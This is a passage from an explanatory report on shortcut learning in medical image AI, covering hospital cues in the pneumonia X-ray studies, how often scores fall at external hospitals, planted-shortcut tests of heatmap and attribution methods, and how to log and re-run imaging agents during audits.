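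- The diseased case comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH with probability *p*(1 − *q*). The baseline ranks this pair correctly.
- Both come from the same hospital with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This is a tie.
- In the remaining pairs, the baseline is wrong.

Since a tie counts as half, the AUC is the first probability plus half of the second:

AUC = *p*(1 − *q*) + ½[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2

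The test set had 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the overall prevalences, that makes about 2,869 diseased and 5,519 healthy cases from Mount Sinai, and 265 diseased and 21,797 healthy cases from the NIH. Mount Sinai's share is then *p* = 2,869/3,134 ≈ 0.915 of the diseased cases and *q* = 5,519/27,316 ≈ 0.202 of the healthy ones, so the AUC is 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2 = 0.5 + 0.713/2 ≈ 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this baseline, which uses no image data, on the actual test set and got an AUC of 0.861.

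The same reasoning nearly reproduces the network's own score. Suppose a model always ranks Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and within each hospital does as well as the real network did (0.805 and 0.733). It correctly ranks every pair in which the Mount Sinai patient has pneumonia and the NIH patient doesn't, and these are 73% of all pairs. Another 18% are pairs within Mount Sinai and 7% are pairs within the NIH. Its AUC would be 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93, almost exactly the network's score. This doesn't prove that the network worked this way, since pneumonia may also have been more obvious in Mount Sinai's sicker patients, but hospital recognition alone is enough to explain the gap.

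### Traces of the hospital in the image

The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of the 22,062 NIH X-rays, 8,386 of the 8,388 from Mount Sinai, and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the side marker, a metal token in the corner of the image that differed between hospitals. An auditor could cover these tokens.

Covering the tokens would probably not have been enough. The researchers divided the network's last layer into 49 regions and checked 100 NIH X-rays. On average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. This suggests that signs of the source were spread over most of the image, perhaps from image processing or compression. The figure may exaggerate the spread, because by the last layer each region also contains information from neighbouring parts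 of the image. The 3-millimetre patches in the photoacoustic study are clearer evidence, because that network received only the patch.

Signatures also exist within a single hospital. Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, without an error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones. The researchers only learned afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. A developer who trains and tests a model at one hospital can therefore have the same problem.

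### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Researchers can test whether a network that recognises the hospital also uses it to diagnose pneumonia by breaking the link between the cue and the label, as the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends. Zech and colleagues did this by building five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every set, and only its distribution between the hospitals varied. The last column below shows the hospital-only baseline, calculated with the formula and assuming test sets with the same proportions.

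| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC inside | AUC in Indiana | Hospital-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis. When prevalence was equal across hospitals, the internal and external scores were practically the same. Since the researchers changed only the prevalence, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the networks also became worse for outside patients is weaker. The external AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.641, but both figures are based on 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and their 95% confidence intervals (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730) overlap.

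These were research models, and the experiment requires retraining, so a hospital can't repeat it on a finished product. A developer can, before release.

Balancing the data is not a reliable fix either. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data can introduce a spurious correlation and lower the model's score on the group it performs worst on. Balancing disease rates tended to help when the two hospitals' rates were very different, but it sometimes gave worse results than training on the original hospital's data alone.

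### How often scores fall

Models often perform worse at new hospitals, though most drops are moderate. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms with both internal and external results. Performance fell for 81% of them. The drop was at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 49% of the 86, and at least 0.10 for 24%. No characteristic of the studies was associated with the size of the drop. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

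Newer reviews cover fewer studies. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03 across six studies of CT and MRI models. A meta-analysis of programs that detect strokes on CT, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), found a pooled sensitivity of 91.2% in internal tests and 59.8% in external ones. The external figure comes from only three studies, so part of the gap may reflect which models were tested externally.

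The reviews measured how far performance fell but did not measure what the models relied on, so none of these numbers is a rate of how often models learn shortcuts.

### How a shortcut can pass

If a cue works at both hospitals, relying on it will not lower the model's score at the new one. The invented drain detector would pass at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs in the same way. Zech and colleagues also give this example, and add that portable scanners could be a similar cue for pneumonia, since doctors everywhere use them for patients too ill to move. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that external validation can expose only features that vary between the populations tested, so adding more hospitals with the same practice doesn't help. Patient positioning was a cue of this kind in the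 COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found signs of both outcomes in one project. They trained a network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias, using German X-rays for COVID-19 and NIH X-rays for the other pneumonias, all cropped to the lung area. The AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. A model that had learned nothing useful would score about 0.5, so a cue the network relied on probably indicated the opposite class in the images from other sources. When both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain, the corresponding AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

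The Spanish-trained network correctly classified 88% of COVID-19 X-rays from Arkansas, and the German-trained one 68%. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that some of the cues learned from the Spanish images also worked in Arkansas, although the Spanish-trained network may instead have learned more about the disease. They then trained the German–NIH network further on 80 images from each of two new sources, and its accuracy on those sources improved. Heatmaps did not show clearly whether it had learned the disease or the new sources' cues.

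A test can also have too few cases to detect a drop in performance. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.046 in Indiana, but with only 39 pneumonia cases the drop was not statistically significant. The NIH network's AUC fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, which had thousands of pneumonia cases, and that drop was highly significant. The margin of error in Indiana was roughly ±0.08. Halving it would take about four times as many cases, or about 15,000 X-rays at the same prevalence. An auditor who can't get that many could include extra patients with pneumonia, since AUC doesn't depend on prevalence.

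Good accuracy at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts. In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026) trained a network on four public collections to classify X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or another viral pneumonia. Its accuracy was 96.8% on public data and 93.7% on 320 X-rays from a hospital and clinics in Kuwait. This is some evidence against the crudest shortcut, because a network that only recognised the public collections would be unlikely to do so well in Kuwait. But the Kuwaiti COVID-19 patients may also have been more likely to have portable X-rays, as in many hospitals, which the network could have used as a cue, and the study doesn't report results by type of scanner. Masoomi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for shortcuts directly, for example by masking the markers, the borders or the area outside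 the lungs, and say they plan to.

### How a sound model can fail

A model that uses only signs of disease can still score lower at a new hospital, for at least three reasons.

At Mount Sinai, the labeling software counted an X-ray as positive for pneumonia even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. A model that learned one definition will seem to make mistakes when tested against the other.

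Mild pneumonia is harder to see on an X-ray, and the two hospitals' patients differed in how sick they were. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners and showed inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients.

**Other patient differences.** One model in the review by Suleman and colleagues detected neck fractures on CT. In a group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity hardly changed (85% and 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Age-related changes in the spine could explain this fall even if the model used no shortcut. The older group had only 50 patients without a fracture, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

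These differences can also make a model look better than it is. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, mentions an external set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. A higher score on external images than on internal ones may also mean that some test images were in the training data.

Comparison with a model trained at the new hospital helps show how hard that hospital's cases are. The Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 at its own hospital to 0.717 at the NIH, a loss of 0.085. But the NIH's own network reached only 0.750 there, so more than half of the loss may be due to harder cases or noisier labels. The NIH network fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, where the local network reached 0.802, so the fall of 0.055 understates how far the NIH network was from what was possible. The local model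 may, however, owe part of its lead to local shortcuts. Radiologists' readings of the same X-rays would be a better but more expensive standard.

### Finding the cause of a fall

When a model scores lower at a new hospital because it relied on a shortcut, the score doesn't identify the shortcut. The token, the scanner, the image compression and the mix of departments all differed between Mount Sinai and Indiana, and Zech and colleagues list their inability to separate such factors as the main limitation of the study. A lower score also doesn't show that the cue was outside the relevant region, since Sourget's networks trained only on the lungs also did poorly on American X-rays.

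*Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared a network trained on yes-or-no labels with one trained on boxes that radiologists had drawn around each lesion. For fractures, the label-trained network had an AUC of 0.93 on internal X-rays but 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside collections, where the box-trained network reached 0.67 and 0.78.

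The researchers also scored how well each network located the disease, from 0 to 1. For collapsed lungs at the original hospital, the label-trained network scored 0.13 and the box-trained one 0.87. The low score was therefore available as a warning before any external test, but it was a rough one because the label-trained network's locations came from heatmaps, which may be imprecise even when the network uses the right region. The two networks also differed in design and image resolution, so the boxes may not account for all of the improvement.

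### Corrected models at new hospitals

A developer who finds a shortcut may retrain the model to remove it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such corrections still work at other hospitals in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnostic task, the patient trait to correct for (age, race, sex, or sex and race together), the correction method and the settings. For each network, they measured the gap between patient groups in the error that matters most in screening, such as the share of enlarged hearts missed.

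Uncorrected networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks whose internal features contained more information about a trait tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations reported. This is consistent with a demographic shortcut but doesn't prove one. In Boston, several correction methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of AUC.

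The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. Networks with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of task and trait, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in another three the relationship between the two gaps was only weakly positive. An external test that reported only the overall AUC would not have revealed this.

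One network that identified X-rays with no abnormality wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at practically equal rates at Stanford. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, so the network wrongly cleared sick women 3.2 points more often than sick men.

Choosing the network whose features contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. But Yang and colleagues point out that removing this information isn't always right, since some demographic traits affect the risk of disease. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, says in Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals should thoroughly test outside models on their own data. An audit therefore needs to retest at the buyer's hospital any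 correction shown to work at the developer's.

### Estimating the fall without a second hospital

Outside data can be hard to get. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose an estimate that needs only the original data. They randomly shuffle the pixels of each image, which destroys all anatomy but keeps the overall mix of dark and bright. They then train a new network on the shuffled images. If it still predicts the diagnosis, they attribute its success to traces of how the hospital acquired the images, and subtract it:

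estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

For a collection of Boston X-rays, the internal AUC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUC was 0.63, which gives an estimated external AUC of 0.72. The network's actual AUC on Stanford X-rays was 0.73. Across 13 data sets, which also included CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and written notes, the average AUC was 0.87 on internal data and 0.68 on external data. The average estimate for external data was 0.64.

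In 8 of 11 comparisons, the estimate was closer than the internal AUC to the external result. For a network trained at Stanford, it was further off than the internal AUC. The estimate was 0.72, but the AUC elsewhere was 0.76 to 0.77, only slightly below the internal 0.79. For heart traces, the estimate was 0.52 and the external result was 0.70.

Such errors are unsurprising, because AUCs from different cues don't add up, and the original network may not use everything that the shuffled one learned. The method also assumes that brightness carries no useful information about disease, although fluid makes a lung whiter. It can't detect a cue that leaves the image's mix of brightness levels unchanged, such as the position of the shoulders. Developers can easily use the method as a warning, but it is a poor substitute for testing at a second hospital.

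A model's performance can drop even between departments in the same hospital network. Ong Ly and colleagues trained a model to detect interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, on diagnostic CT scans. Its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.66 on scans from the network's radiotherapy department, which had its own scanners and protocols. The radiotherapy patients all had lung cancer, so the scanners may not be the only reason for the drop.

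Their results also suggest that pooling data from different hospitals doesn't remove the problem. The Boston network scored 0.73 on Stanford X-rays, and a network trained on both Boston and NIH data scored 0.69.

### Choosing sites that break the correlation

An auditor who suspects a cue learns most from a site where the cue is no longer associated with the disease. The formula for the hospital-only baseline helps find such a site, because it applies to any cue that is either present or absent. Here *p* is the share of diseased patients with the cue, and *q* is the share of healthy patients with it. The table applies the formula to the drain detector at four invented sites.

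| Site | Collapsed lung, with drain | No collapsed lung, with drain | AUC of the drain detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 2% | 0.89 |
| Another hospital with the same practice | 79% | 3% | 0.88 |
| Emergency department, before treatment | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Ward where most lungs have re-expanded | 40% | 70% | 0.35 |

The detector would pass a test at the second hospital. Tests in the emergency department would reveal its reliance on the drain, as would tests on the ward, where the cue points to the wrong answer. The performance of a real model that uses both the lung and the drain would drop less, but the sites should rank in the same order.

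The auditor can begin by counting how many patients at each candidate site have the disease, the cue, both or neither. A site is useful only if it has enough patients in the rare groups, such as those with a chest drain but no collapsed lung. If the cue is linked to the disease at every site, the auditor can select patients so that the cue is equally common in those with and without the disease, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures.

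When a model may be relying on the scanner as a cue, how a test hospital assigns patients to machines matters more than which hospital it is. A good site sends similar patients to two different scanners or has recently replaced a scanner. Imaging the same patients on both scanners is even better because the disease can't differ between the two sets of images, though with X-rays this means extra radiation.

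To keep other differences between the sites as small as possible, the same readers should label all the images by the same rules, and the auditor should compare patients of similar severity. The auditor should report results separately for each site and for patients with and without the cue, because pooling can recreate the inflated score that Zech and colleagues found. The auditor should also use the threshold set for the product. In the pneumonia study, the researchers chose a new threshold for each test set, which a hospital with a finished product may not be able to do.

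## How well the methods find shortcuts planted on purpose

Documented cases include only the faults that somebody found, so we can't tell from them how often an audit works. Researchers measure this with *planted shortcuts*. They add a false cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, train a model on them and confirm that it relies on the cue. They also train a comparison model without the cue. Because they know which model relies on the cue, they can count a method's hits, misses and false alarms.

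### What a detection rate is worth

Suppose an auditor tests 100 models, 30 of which rely on a shortcut. The method detects 80% of these faulty models and raises a false alarm for 20% of the sound ones, so it flags 24 faulty models and 14 sound ones. Of the 38 flagged models, 63% are faulty. The other 62 pass, including 6 faulty ones.

If only 5 of the 100 models were faulty, the same method would flag 4 of them and 19 sound ones, so only 17% of its warnings would be right. With a share *π* of faulty models, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of warnings that are right is

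*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a method that flags every model detects 100% of the faults. Measuring either rate precisely also takes many models. For example, detecting the planted shortcut in 24 of 30 models gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 90%. Most published trials measure how well a heatmap matches the planted cue, which gives neither rate.

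### How heatmaps work

Developers often offer heatmaps as evidence that a model uses the right part of an image. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), for example, applied seven methods to chest X-rays of patients with confirmed findings and concluded from the maps that the predictions came from relevant anatomy rather than confounders.

A gradient-based heatmap estimates how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation is like the one used to adjust the weights in training, but it continues back to the pixels. The raw map is noisy, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at steps between a blank image and the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM weights each pattern detected by the last convolutional layer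 by its effect on the score and adds up the results, which gives a coarse blob.

SHAP instead averages each part's contribution over different combinations of hidden parts. Suppose a model's score for collapsed lung is 0.1 with both the lung and the drain hidden, 0.5 with only the lung visible, 0.7 with only the drain visible and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the lung adds 0.4 if the drain is hidden and 0.2 if it is visible, so the lung's contribution is the average, 0.3. Revealing the drain adds 0.6 if the lung is hidden and 0.4 if it is visible, so the drain's contribution is 0.5. The two contributions add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both parts visible and the score with both hidden.

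Some heatmaps hardly depend on the model. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which many maps stayed much the same after researchers randomised the model's weights. Such maps often just trace edges, which is dangerous with melanoma because the border of a lesion is a real diagnostic sign. Grad-CAM and SHAP passed the randomisation check on the melanoma networks that Young and colleagues trained. But the maps from three networks with the same AUC of 0.85 differed by an average of 20% on a measure of visual similarity. In one case, a network mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, and its map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. The map gives a reason to test the corners, but doesn't prove that they caused the error.

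A saliency map is easier to judge when the cue was planted. In an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network trained with a false marker classified 98% of marked images correctly but only 63% of clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point was on the marker in 96% of plain gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On clean images, it was in the same place in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps, although that corner was empty. The textbook counts the clean-image result in Grad-CAM's favour, which is reasonable if the network uses the marker's absence as evidence. But an auditor who didn't know about the marker would see only a bright patch over an empty corner.

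### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To check that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the planted class, and as sound only if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

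They tested three families of explanation:

- **Heatmaps.** They used plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.
- **Concept tests.** In a method called TCAV, the auditor collects images that share a feature, such as a tag, and finds the direction in the model's activations that separates them from other images. The method then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class.
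- **Rankings of training images.** This method estimates which training images had the most influence on the model's result for a given test image.

The researchers compared each heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and one above 0.75 is high. The similarity should be high for models that rely on the tag and low for models that ignore it.

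| Heatmap | Hand, faulty model | Hand, sound model | Knee, faulty model | Knee, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The faulty models usually scored higher, but often only slightly. In the dog task, the plain gradient maps even matched the tag slightly better for the sound models (0.76) than for the faulty ones (0.71). A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. The maps also largely failed to show reliance on the blurred background, with a similarity to the ideal map of only 0.13 to 0.31 on the X-rays.

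To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the cue, the researchers compared maps of faulty and sound models on images without it. They conclude that the maps would not have revealed the tag. Their results are less clear, because on the X-rays three of the four methods gave maps with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.39 between the two models, so the maps did look different. But an auditor rarely has a sound version of the model for comparison, and Young and colleagues found that the maps of equally accurate models can differ anyway.

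The concept test detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers checked for them, but not the blur. It produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers checked only for anatomy, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results for faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective with the stripes and the blur.

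For all three cues, including the blur, more of the top-ranked training images contained the cue when the test image did. An auditor would still have to choose a test image with the cue and then notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely wouldn't recommend) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers told one group that the model might rely on a false cue. The table gives the median ratings.

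| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people who hadn't been told about possible cues a little more cautious about faulty models, but not enough to reject them. Only people who had been told about the cues and also had the concept test gave the faulty models a median rating below 3. The participants were not radiologists judging X-rays, and a radiologist might be more suspicious of a heatmap that highlights a hospital tag. Still, the study is good evidence that showing someone a heatmap and asking whether the model seems reliable is a poor audit.

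### Better and worse heatmaps

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reports more encouraging results with other methods. Its models detected enlarged hearts on X-rays from CheXpert, and the planted cues were a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanted strip covering the bottom of the image. The cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with enlarged hearts, depending on the training set. The test images had the same proportion as the training images, and the AUC rose to nearly 1 as that proportion increased, so an ordinary test would have given models higher scores for relying on the cue.

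The researchers tested up to 100 X-rays for each combination, using only those where adding the cue changed the model's answer. They scored each map by the share of the cue's pixels that fell within the brightest 10% of the map. A random map would score about 0.1, and a perfect map would score 1.

SHAP did best of the five methods that work on an existing model. Its results were excellent for the tag but weak for the vertical lines, probably because it hides and scores whole segments of the image, and a small tag fits inside one. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had similar scores whether or not the model relied on the cue, which is consistent with its false alarms in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. Neither LIME, which also hides segments, nor a method that edits the image was among the best.

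Attri-Net had the most balanced results, but it is a classifier that makes its diagnoses from its own heatmaps, so an auditor can't apply it to someone else's product. It can summarise what it has learned about a disease in one picture. In the follow-up paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), the planted text "CXR-ROOM1" was legible in the picture for an enlarged heart, so an auditor could have found it without already suspecting it. The text was also faintly visible in the picture for oedema, although the researchers had added it only to X-rays of enlarged hearts.

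Sun and colleagues' findings don't contradict those of Adebayo and colleagues, who hadn't tested SHAP or Attri-Net. In their X-ray study, Sun and colleagues also scored the maps against cues whose location they knew, and they left testing whether people would notice the cues to future work.

### Local and diffuse cues

Heatmaps show location, so they are poorly suited to cues spread over the whole image. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) looked instead at how deep in the network shortcuts appear. They found that a cue's visual complexity was related to both the layer at which it appeared and how much the model relied on it.

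*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) compared two kinds of planted shortcut, faint noise over the whole image and a small square in a fixed or random place. The team attached probes at different depths in networks trained to detect collapsed lungs. Compared with a network trained on clean images, the one trained with noise became overconfident in the earliest layers, while those trained with squares became overconfident only in later layers. The depth at which overconfidence appears can help distinguish a scanner trace from an object, but the comparison requires a network trained on clean images.

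The same study shows how the strength of the planted link affects a model. The table gives the difference in sensitivity between X-rays where the cue matches the training pattern and X-rays where it doesn't, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How consistently the cue went with the disease in training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
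| 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At 100%, the models depended on the cue almost completely, so a method that detects this dependence may still miss the weaker dependence at 75%. Noise can also cause false alarms. On skin photographs, the gap was 0.41 for a network trained on clean images and 0.25 for one trained with noise at 75%, so an auditor who relied on the gap would have wrongly suspected the network trained on clean images. The researchers think noise destroys useful texture, so even a model that never learned to use noise as a cue reacts to it.

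*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* uses heatmaps from a whole test set to look for both local and diffuse cues. The method divides the images into regions and ranks them by their average importance to the audited model. It then compares this ranking with those of two other models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a patient trait such as sex. The audited model may be using the trait as a shortcut if its ranking resembles the trait model's. The method can distinguish local from diffuse cues and works even when the cue isn't visible, but the auditor has to specify the trait and train both extra models.

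Another approach, SpRAy, clusters heatmaps in the hope that images with an unknown cue will end up together. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that it struggled when features were complex and when very few images broke the link between cue and label. In a medical collection, those few images might come from untreated patients. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds that shortcuts can be rare or change position, which makes them easy to miss when a reviewer looks at one map at a time.

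### Methods compared on the same model

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on classifiers that were built from Gemma 3 and received both an image and a text. In one test, the classifier labeled chest X-rays and their reports as normal or abnormal. The researchers had added a hospital tag to 6% of the 2,182 studies as a false sign of abnormality. When the tag contradicted the other evidence, the classifier followed the tag 97% of the time.

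CMA edits the image and the report together until the classifier changes its answer. It then restores only the original image, and separately only the original text, to measure how much of the original score each brings back. A prediction is suspicious if the balance of influence between image and text is unusual for that classifier. The image's share of the influence averaged 28% without the planted tag and 78% with it.

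The table compares the seven methods that could score single predictions. The first column gives the AUC for distinguishing predictions that followed the tag from predictions made without a tag. The second gives the overlap between the tag and the area the method highlighted or edited, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | AUC for detecting the shortcut | Overlap with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | 1.00 | 0.84 |
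| InterSHAP | 1.00 | Not available |
| EAGLE | 0.995 | 0.07 |
| MultiViz | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.36 | 0.08 |

A method can evidently detect that something is wrong without locating it, as EAGLE did. SHAP had low overlap here but succeeded in the study by Sun and colleagues. The results may differ because this measure penalises a map for highlighting other areas and theirs didn't, and because the two studies used different versions of SHAP.

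At one threshold, CMA flagged all the predictions that followed the tag and none of those without it. At a looser threshold, the false-alarm rate was 6.7%. But each group had at most 10 X-rays, and with no false alarms in 10 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. In a similar test with handwritten digits, at the threshold that gave no false alarms, CMA flagged only 74% of the predictions that had followed a false cue in the text.

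These rates also count predictions within one faulty classifier, so they don't measure how often CMA would distinguish a faulty classifier from a sound one. CMA also depends on the shortcut being uncommon, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected. A tag in 6% of studies stands out, but a chest drain present in most patients with a collapsed lung would be part of the classifier's normal behaviour.

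The nearest example of detection and false-alarm rates measured across many data sets comes from outside imaging. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports a method that found 79% of planted shortcuts in time-series data, with no false alarms on clean data sets.

A search found no trials that test plain occlusion with a mask, or causal patching, against planted cues, although some may exist. SHAP also works by hiding parts of an image, so its results give some indication of how well occlusion works. Counterfactual edits have been tested more. Weng and colleagues varied how often a pacemaker or drain appeared with the disease, which is close to planting a shortcut, but they measured the average change in the model's score rather than hits and false alarms.

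### How far planted cues resemble real ones

Planted cues are often crude, such as a tag that always appears in the same corner, covers nothing important and has no medical connection with the disease. A real cue such as a chest drain varies in shape and position, overlaps the lung and is there because of the disease. Researchers also tend to select models or images for which the planted cue clearly changes the answer, whereas a real model may combine a weak shortcut with actual signs of disease. The methods would therefore probably detect real cues less often than planted ones, particularly if the auditor in the planted test knew what to look for.

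Pedersen and colleagues also checked whether scanner traces appear at the same depths as planted noise, but the results were ambiguous, as they were for chest drains. For enlarged hearts, the probes' confidence developed similarly for both makes of scanner. For collapsed lungs, it jumped in the early layers, as it did with planted noise. But only four of the test X-rays with a collapsed lung came from one of the scanners, and that scanner's images also had an "R" marker, which is a local cue.

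A developer can make a test with a planted shortcut more realistic by copying the suspected cue. To test for reliance on drains, for example, the developer could add realistic drains to training images at several levels of association with the disease, including none, and train several networks at each level. An auditor who doesn't know which networks are which then tries to identify the faulty ones. The resulting detection rates apply only to drains in that kind of network, so another cue, such as a trace left by the scanner, would need its own trial.

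## Auditing agents that zoom, use tools and explain themselves

Each step an agent takes can bring in new evidence, such as a close-up of the image, another program's output, an earlier scan or a note from the patient's record. A chest drain could therefore determine the answer even if the agent itself never reacts to drains, because the agent might call a collapsed-lung classifier that does. The agent can also draw a box around the lung and describe its edge even when neither affected the answer.

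### What to log and what to change

The auditor first needs a complete record of the run. *GAZE* (2026) describes a brain MRI agent that has the tools of a radiologist's viewer, such as zoom, contrast adjustment and comparison of the two sides of the brain, plus two tools for searching the literature. The agent keeps a trace of every tool call. A trace shows what information the agent received, but to find out which of it the agent used, the auditor has to change one input and run the agent again.

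| Where evidence enters | What to log | What to change in a re-run |
|---|---|---|
| First image | The pixels the model received, after any resizing | Erase the finding or a suspected cue; add a control edit |
| Question and instructions | The full text, including hidden instructions | Reword it without changing the meaning |
| Crop or contrast change | Coordinates or settings, and the image returned | Return a crop of the same size from elsewhere |
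| Another tool's output | The tool's version, input and raw output | Reverse the finding |
| Earlier images and reports | The documents, their dates and the search that found them | Remove them, or use another patient's |

The log should also include the final answer, the box, the stated reasoning, the model version and the sampling settings.

In a *live* re-run, the agent continues freely after the change and may crop a different area or call another tool, so the auditor can measure the change's total effect. In a *frozen* re-run, the auditor keeps the other recorded inputs fixed, which helps to show how the change produced its effect.

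### Findings from tools and records

*CXReasonAgent* (2026) presents an agent that bases its diagnoses on measurements from chest X-ray tools. The paper acknowledges that the agent may pass on a tool's mistakes and that nobody has established whether it can detect them.

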